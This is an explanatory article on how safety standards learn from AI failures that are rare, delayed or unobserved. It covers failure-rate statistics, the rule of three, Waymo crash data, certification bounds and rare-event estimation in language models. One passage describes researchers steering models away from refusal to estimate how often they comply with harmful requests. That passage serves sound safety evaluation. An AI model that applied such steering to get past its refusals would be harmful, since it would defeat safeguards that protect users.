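# Safety standards for AI systems whose failures are rare, delayed or hard to observe

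## How safety standards learn from failures, and when they cannot

A safety standard is a stated requirement that a system or its maker must meet for the system to count as acceptably safe. Some standards have the force of law, like the rules on car brakes and medicine bottles. Others are voluntary, and firms follow them because customers or insurers expect it. Governments and companies now write both kinds for artificial intelligence (AI), covering chatbots, self-driving cars and software agents that carry out tasks for users.

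In older fields, regulators improve standards largely by seeing how often products that meet them fail, then tightening or relaxing the rules in response. This works only if people can see and count the failures. Some AI failures are too rare to count, some cause harm after the maker has replaced the system, and some go unnoticed.

### What a standard can fix

A standard can specify a result, a design or a way of working. This division follows *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by whether the regulator intervenes at an organisation's output, action or planning stage.

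Child-resistant packaging is an everyday example of a standard that sets a required result. Under the US Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 (PPPA), sellers must put many medicines and household chemicals in packages that small children struggle to open. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children in the test must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 80% must fail within ten. Sellers can use any package that passes, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) forbids the Commission to prescribe specific designs.

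A building code that sets a maximum height for stair steps regulates the staircase's design. An inspector can check compliance with a tape measure, without counting falls.

Some standards specify a way of working, as in meat processing. US law has long required inspectors to look at carcasses and smell them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture kept those inspections but also required meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they can control those hazards, set their own limit at each point, and record what they do when a limit is breached. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, in which a rule requires an organisation to analyse and manage its own risks without fixing the design or the result.

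The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that people use labels such as "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, and sometimes call management-based rules performance-based merely because they leave firms some freedom. The term "outcome-based" causes similar confusion in AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, describes current AI standards as "almost exclusively process-based" and calls for "outcome-based" ones, meaning standards on what a system must demonstrably do before release. Outcome-based revision, by contrast, means changing a standard in response to the failures observed among systems that met it. A regulator can revise prescriptive, performance-based and management-based standards in this way.

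### The outcome-based loop

Regulators learn from failures in a loop of five steps. People use the systems, someone sees failures, investigators find causes, the regulator changes the rule, and later failures show whether the change helped. Child-resistant packaging went through most of these steps in public, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) documents the process in some detail.

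The Commission wrote its original tests before child-resistant caps were common, so it had no data on how families would handle them. In addition to the test on children, it required that 90 out of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 be able to open the package and close it properly within five minutes. Over the next two decades of use, childhood poisonings fell significantly but did not stop. In 1994, US emergency rooms treated an estimated 130,000 children under five for actual or suspected poisoning.

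The cause was that many adults found the caps such a nuisance that they left them off or replaced them. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of those said they did so because it was hard to use; 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one, 59% of them for the same reason. A separate study of medicines that children had swallowed found that 17% had come in child-resistant packaging that was not properly secured at the time. The Commission therefore changed the adult test. In the new test, 100 people aged 50 to 70 must open the package within five minutes, then open and reclose it within one minute. The Commission expected that adults would more often keep the caps on if they were easier to use.

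This case was about as favourable as a regulator could hope for, because there were many failures, a poisoned child usually falls ill quickly, and hospital staff can recognise poisoning. Even so, the Commission published its first notice on the subject in 1983 and did not require packages to pass the new adult test until January 1998. When it issued the final rule in 1995, its latest complete figures on deaths were for 1992. The fifth step, comparing poisonings before and after the change, could begin only after 1998.

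Engineers learn from failures within individual companies, and commercial aviation does so across a whole industry. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the company-level approach to AI. They treat retraining a model or narrowing an agent's permissions as a repair, and compare failure rates before and after the repair.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

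That comparison requires a failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in tasks, hours or miles. Pan and colleagues show how much exposure matters with records from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode (not crashes), and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so Zoox's rate was about seven times higher, at 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles compared with 0.083 for Waymo. California requires companies to report their mileage, but nobody publishes anything equivalent for most AI systems.

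Two more quantities stand between the failures that happen and the failures that anyone can read about. One is the lag, the time between a failure and the appearance of its harm. The other is the detection probability, the chance that someone notices a failure which has surfaced and records it as a failure. Putting the four together gives a simple model:

**Expected failures on record = exposure × failure rate × share surfaced so far × detection probability**

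This expository model is meant to distinguish four problems. Nobody has fitted it to data, but its parts have good precedents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, draw on epidemiology to argue that raw incident counts mix up exposure, harm per unit of exposure and the propensity to report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, work with the same factors and also correct for reporting delay. They found a mean delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars. Late reporting makes the recent record incomplete in the same way that late harm does.

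Suppose an AI system handles 100 million tasks and fails once in every million, which makes 100 failures. If a tenth of those failures have caused harm so far, and people notice a tenth of the harmful ones, one failure is on record. The table compares this case with others that also involve 100 million tasks.

| Situation | Failures per million tasks | Share surfaced | Detection probability | Failures that occur | Expected on record |
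|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 1 | 1% | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Unobserved | 1 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Partly delayed, partly unobserved | 1 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 1 |

The expected record is the same in the last four rows, even though the system in one of them is a hundred times safer than in the others. Someone who has only the record cannot tell which row describes the system.

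They would also struggle to notice the system getting worse. If the true failure rate doubles, the expected count rises from 100 to 200 where every failure is visible, and chance variation of about ten either way will not hide that. In the bottom row, the expected count rises only from one to two. If failures occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of recording none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. The chance of an empty record is therefore e^(−1), or 37%, before the doubling and e^(−2), or 14%, after it. A regulator who acted only on two or more recorded failures would have a 41% chance of missing the doubling and a 26% chance of acting when nothing had changed.

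Real records will usually be harder to interpret than this. One flaw in a widely used model can cause a burst of failures, which breaks the assumption of independence. Pan and colleagues found that monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as a Poisson model predicts at Waymo, and about three times as much at Pony AI. The factors are also correlated, since people are more likely to notice a dramatic failure than a mild one. The model also counts failures without weighting them by severity.

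### Small factors in practice

There is fairly strong evidence that detection rates can be very low. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, with the collisions that companies must by law report to California. The database recorded no incidents in 54% of the months, though companies kept reporting collisions to California throughout the period. The two records don't cover exactly the same events, but the database covered more places and more kinds of car, so its scope can't explain the empty months. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat a gap in the database as "absence of evidence", not as evidence that no harm occurred.

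Recorded incidents can also increase while the failure rate falls, if people use the systems more. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support over them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, and the estimated number of bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But the number of relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to roughly a third. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because they extend figures that OpenAI published about its own products to every other chatbot. However, the gap between a dozen entries and several million conversations is too wide for this uncertainty to matter much.

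Some harms rarely enter incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency, subtle persuasion and other slow-building harms rarely produce a single reportable event. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that plausible errors look like ordinary work, and that people who come to rely on a system may lose the habits that would have caught its mistakes. If so, the chance of detecting an error can fall while use grows, though their perspective paper does not estimate how common this is. Records of AI agent incidents are also biased towards sources that publish. One independent research site supplies the largest block of entries in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which states that its counts should not be used to estimate incidence.

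When harm is rare, near misses can add to the evidence. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unsafe action; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Legal and voluntary definitions differ. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts near harms, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of harm that has occurred. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

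### Tested generalisations

A standard can also rest on a tested generalisation, meaning a general claim that links something measurable about a system to its safety and that someone has checked on cases other than those it came from. For example, a maker of lifting slings pulls samples until they break, works out how strength depends on material and width, and confirms the relation on fresh samples. It can then assign load ratings to thousands of other slings without breaking them or waiting for accidents. This is more than a count of passed tests, because a run of tests without a failure limits the plausible failure rate only to the extent that the run is long and resembles real use.

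Testing of child-resistant packaging relies on the same kind of inference. A manufacturer that makes a package in five sizes may be able to test only the smallest, middle and largest if it has good grounds for predicting how the other two will perform. But Commission staff recommend a new test whenever the material, manufacturing process, contents or combination of cap and container changes. They also recommend one after complaints or incident reports, so failures in use still provide a check on the tests.

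The old adult test shows why that check matters. It rested on the idea that if nine in ten adults under 46 could work a package within five minutes, adults would use it properly at home. Yet when 800 people aged 18 to 45 tried typical reclosable packages that had passed, between 22% and 64% found them difficult, depending on the type. The Commission had investigated because poisonings continued. When an AI system's failures are seldom recorded, nothing may prompt a similar investigation, so anyone relying on a generalisation about its safety has to look for cases that would refute it.

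## What testing without a failure can show

A long run of tests with no failures is the most obvious evidence a developer can offer for a system that rarely fails. A short calculation shows how much such a run proves.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, such a run would be a remarkable fluke, so a tester who sees one can rule out high values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the line falls where pn = 3:

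**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is one failure in 1,000. The rule also works with hours or miles in place of trials. Raising the confidence level to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, while a single failure during the run changes it to 4.7 at 95% confidence. A tester who restarts the count after each failure until a run is clean needs a sequential test, which corrects for the repeated attempts.

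The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, so the true rate could be anywhere below it. A system that never fails will pass 3,000 trials, but a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials will also pass them all about 74% of the time.

### A billion hours

Civil aviation has the best-known target for very high reliability, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine running continuously. A thousand machines would still need more than three centuries, and nobody could change their software during that time.

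The target is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, meeting it still leaves about a one in ten chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems. But the target excluded software faults. The avionics software standard they quote set no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters knew of no way to measure them with enough confidence. Airliners reached their safety record by other means, including decades of learning from accidents.

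Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In one command-and-control system, after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had risen from about 22 times the estimated mean to about 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and those that remain each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

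### What prior knowledge can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. An engineer may also know that the design is simple, or that the same team's earlier products worked well. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution for the failure rate λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging over that distribution gives the chance that the system will run for a further t hours:

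**P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

With a flat prior on a constant failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. The same prior also gives the rule of three, which puts a 95% probability on the failure rate being below 3/t₀ per hour.

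Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, so they also work backwards from a desired conclusion to the prior it requires. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have put that chance at 46% before the test began, so the test added only four percentage points.

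A good track record can justify some prior confidence, but less than one might expect. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all n attempts, and we began with no view about how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system misses its target, even if the project closely resembles the previous ten.

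Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same limit in 1993 and argued that adding separately written backup programs doesn't remove it. If the programs failed independently, several mediocre ones could together make a very reliable system, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing. The experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review found that separately written versions do improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that makes one version fail is often hard for the others too. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, so a developer can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they would all fail at once.

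Conservative Bayesian inference aims to use prior evidence without overclaiming. An engineer states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a demanding design target, because they would have to make up much of a complete distribution over failure rates. The analysis then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose a standard requires a failure rate below p, and an engineer is 90% confident before testing that the system meets a design target so far below p that we can treat it as zero. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of probability just above p, where an inadequate system is hardest to detect. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the system meets the standard are 9e^(pn) to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 0.75/p trials, a quarter of the number the rule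 of three requires. If the engineer starts with only 50% confidence, it takes about 2.9/p, almost as many as the rule of three. Starting at 90% would reduce aviation's 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which is still far too many to run, and somebody would have to justify the 90% with evidence other than the test.

A more practical response is to design the wider system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed an assessor to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability that was needed. About 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

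### How far self-driving cars have come

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving without a break at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

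Testing requires the least driving when the cars have a perfect record. If self-driving cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 215 billion if the improvement were only 5%. Testing for more common events requires far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the rate of reported crashes. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before release.

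Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles in commercial service without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. This doesn't settle the question about deaths, because their figure assumed a run with no deaths, and Waymo's comparison doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, since it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The benchmarks also differ. Kalra and Paddock used all US roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

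The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
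| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Death alone | No comparison | No comparison | Too few miles |

Three serious crashes are enough to show a clear difference from the human benchmark because many more would be expected at the human rate. A 95% interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is about 85% below the benchmark.

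In three of the five areas, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Those three zeros carry very different weight.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of seeing none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

By the rule of three, recording no crashes becomes persuasive evidence of a rate below the benchmark once the benchmark predicts about three. Austin has just passed that point, but Atlanta hasn't. Some types of crash are also still hard to judge. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but it had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where the benchmark predicted thirteen, and that difference is not statistically significant.

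These figures come from Waymo, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data for others to check. The newest peer-reviewed crash-rate study on its list, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. That is close enough to the later figure that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

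Rates based on only a few crashes can vary widely by chance. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles, or about three crashes. The rate over the whole record is now 0.67. The increase doesn't show that the cars got worse, because three crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2, and Waymo has since changed where it drives.

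### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and AI tests often aren't independent. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 1,000 prompts, consisting of 100 small variations on each of ten questions. If the variations on a question always pass or fail together, the developer has effectively run ten trials. The bound is then about 26%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent trials would give.

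The system also has to stay the same. A software update may remove one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and they see no way to become confident in the new version except to run it for a long time without a failure. Pan and colleagues apply this to AI systems, where a change to the prompt, the tools or the documents the model retrieves may invalidate earlier evidence even if the model hasn't changed.

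Waymo pools miles from many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. The pooled record measures how the service has affected road safety so far, but it can't show that the latest release is as good as the earlier ones, so Waymo relies on separate tests before each release for that. Waymo reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one release would need three or four weeks without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark for serious injuries. It would need about 16 months without a death to show that it beats the national death rate, and a company that updates its software every few months would replace the release before then.

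Finally, the tests have to match the operating profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system encounters in use. Suppose a chatbot passes 10,000 tests, of which 100 are about medicine. The overall bound is 0.03%, but the bound for medical questions alone is 3%. If a hospital then adopts the chatbot and a fifth of its questions are medical, the overall failure rate could be 0.6% and still be consistent with the tests. That is twenty times the original bound, with no change to the system. Waymo's record has the same limitation. Its comparison excludes freeways, its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

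All of these calculations also assume that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so testers who notice 10% of failures can support only a bound ten times higher than 3/n. An AI service can handle 3 billion tasks far more quickly than aircraft can fly 3 billion hours, but 3 billion tasks without a recorded failure prove little if nobody checked the answers.

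### Certifying a bound before release

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose that regulators use statistical bounds as a condition of release. An authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, since both are public decisions about how much risk to accept. The developer would then test the system and receive a certificate only if an upper bound on the system's failure probability was no higher than δ. A regulator could repeat the test without seeing inside the model. Choosing δ publicly before the test would be better than letting developers decide what counts as safe enough.

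For an image classifier, the test starts with a photo that the network labels correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. The tester makes many copies with random disturbances no larger than ε, runs them through the network, and records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their average and spread determine how often a wrong label will score above a chosen threshold. The tester can therefore estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures, even if no copy in the sample crossed the threshold. The tester repeats the process for many photos and averages the results.

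The conclusion then depends on the scores following a bell curve. Testers check the fit with a standard statistical test and, if the scores fail it, rescale them and try again. But passing shows only that the curve fits in the range the data cover. The most extreme of 1,000 scores will typically lie a little over three standard deviations from the average, whereas a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations out, so the sample doesn't show whether the curve holds that far out.

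Language models often fail even the initial check. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores frequently did not follow a normal distribution, even after rescaling. In that case, Levy and Perl would either narrow the range of disturbances until the scores do, or count every possible case, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

Some evidence suggests that the method is accurate at ordinary failure rates. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. In the language-model experiment, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is good accuracy when the system fails about 5% of the time, as it did there, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a failure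 rate of one in a billion.

The last step allows for luck in which photos the tester drew. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Because this bound holds for any distribution of those values, it requires very large samples. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size for δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photos, even if every photo has an estimated failure probability of zero.

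Counting trials without a failure would require 4.6 billion of them. The two figures differ because counting requires a sample proportional to 1/δ, while Hoeffding's inequality requires one proportional to 1/δ². At δ = 1%, counting requires about 460 trials and Hoeffding's inequality about 23,000 photos, so certification in this form is feasible for modest targets but not for the proposal's aviation target.

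Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system. They divide the disturbances into glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weight each by how often a car would meet it, and require the total to stay below one failure in a billion hours. The example is only a walk-through, with no sample size, measured failure rate or certified bound, and they leave testing on a deployed system to future work. The example also compares a failure probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so comparing the two numbers would first require working out how errors on single images lead to braking failures.

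Even a correctly calculated bound would cover only the disturbances in ε, applied to the kinds of photo in the sample. The test starts from photos that the network labels correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in a clear image. It also leaves out heavy snow if the authority specified only glare, scratches and noise. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can also miss a narrow set of disturbances that would reliably make the network fail. They would require a new certificate after any material update or change of use, and they want a monitor in the car that recognises conditions outside ε and triggers a fallback manoeuvre. The certificate would not cover failures of the monitor itself.

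## Estimating failure rates too low to count

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failure in 10,000 trials can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. The two main ways to estimate lower rates from a test of that size are to make failures more common and then correct for the increase, or to measure how close each trial came to failing and extrapolate.

### Drawing dangerous cases more often

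In importance sampling, a tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then weights each case by its true probability divided by its probability in the test:

**Weight = probability in use / probability in the test**

**Estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed trials / number of trials**

Suppose a self-driving car meets a stopped vehicle hidden behind a bend on one trip in 1,000, and crashes on 1% of those trips. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips, so 10,000 simulated trips in ordinary traffic would probably include no crash. If the tester instead puts a hidden vehicle into half of the 10,000 trips, about 50 will end in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by the hidden vehicle's frequency in ordinary traffic divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, which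 matches the true rate. The count of 50 would typically vary by about seven either way by chance, an error of 14%.

The estimate is this good only if the tester knows which kinds of trip lead to failures. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000 because of a fault that nobody has noticed, which doubles the true rate. The tester puts hidden vehicles into 99% of the trips, leaving only 100 ordinary ones. In 999 tests out of 1,000, none of those 100 trips ends in a crash, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test, one of them does, and because that crash has a weight of about 100, it raises the estimate to 1%, which is 500 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is badly wrong.

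A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the trials from ordinary use. If that share is a half, no weight can exceed 2, and one unexpected crash would make the estimate about ten times too high instead of 500 times. But 5,000 ordinary trips would have only a 5% chance of revealing the unnoticed fault. If none of them ends in a crash, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 60 crashes per 100,000 ordinary trips.

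### Finding the dangerous cases in a simulator

Accelerated driving tests apply this idea to traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres more often. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same learning technique.

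Often nobody knows in advance which conditions are dangerous. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, has worked on finding them with a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts where a slower simulator will show failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the procedure. Engineers first simulate a few starting conditions and fit the surrogate to the results. They then use the surrogate to choose more conditions to simulate, mostly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe. For the main test, they draw some conditions from the predicted failure region and the rest from ordinary operation, then weight the results and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

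The bound comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a collaboration between DNV and the University of California, Berkeley. With confidence 1 − β:

**Failure rate ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))**

Here N is the number of trials, m is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest weight the test allows. If the surrogate finds the failures accurately, V is small and the bound quickly approaches the true rate.

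Dietrich and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems. One was a car's adaptive cruise control, which fails if the car hits the vehicle ahead. They took a set of starting conditions that was safe if the car braked hard, then tested it with gentler braking. The failures lay in a small region at the edge of the set, and the weighted bound approached the true rate of 0.845% faster than a bound from ordinary sampling. The other was a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure rate was about 1.37%, and after a million simulated flights the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one 1.43%. The gain was modest partly because the surrogate missed some of the failures.

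Failure rates near 1% are high by the standards of aviation or even road deaths, and the bound would not help much with lower rates. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, nearly three times the upper bound of 3/N from N ordinary trials without a failure. A guarantee has to allow for failures outside the region the engineers targeted, and targeted testing samples those no more often than ordinary testing does. Importance sampling can therefore give a good estimate of a very low rate from a small test, but this bound cannot guarantee a rate that low.

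### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in language models, the technology underlying chatbots. They used three very small models and asked how often random text would make a model rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

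Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal calculations without finding any input that produced the token. The better of those two split the internal state for each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and all four methods did better than ordinary sampling, though one only barely.

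Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation from a model's internals is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when the search can't find inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. A search could not find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random would still give an estimate of that output's probability.

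Failed searches also occurred in practice. According to Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

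**P(failure) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2 from level 1) × … × P(failure from the last level)**

The tester scores a set of samples by how close they come to failure, keeps those above a threshold, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine thresholds, the last of which is failure itself, the estimated probability of failure is one in a billion. The copies come from a statistical model of the language model's internal states, so errors in the statistical model carry over into the estimate.

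Estimating failure rates for larger models answering real questions needs a different approach, because a model can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

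To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal state away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so they could calculate these weights directly. They also mixed in the original model to limit the weights. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

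Nobody has checked the method at much lower probabilities. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples, yet some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The method periodically gives more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that look likely to become harmful. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

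### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

These methods estimate a probability for a given query or a specified source of inputs. A developer also needs to know how likely the worst query is to cause a failure, among far more queries than it can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast this.

Each test query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if no answer in the test was harmful, because a query with a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour is more worrying than one with a one in a billion chance. The method converts p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the sample.

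Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions these scores will lie close to a straight line. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores:

**log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b**

The tester estimates a and b from the ten points. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

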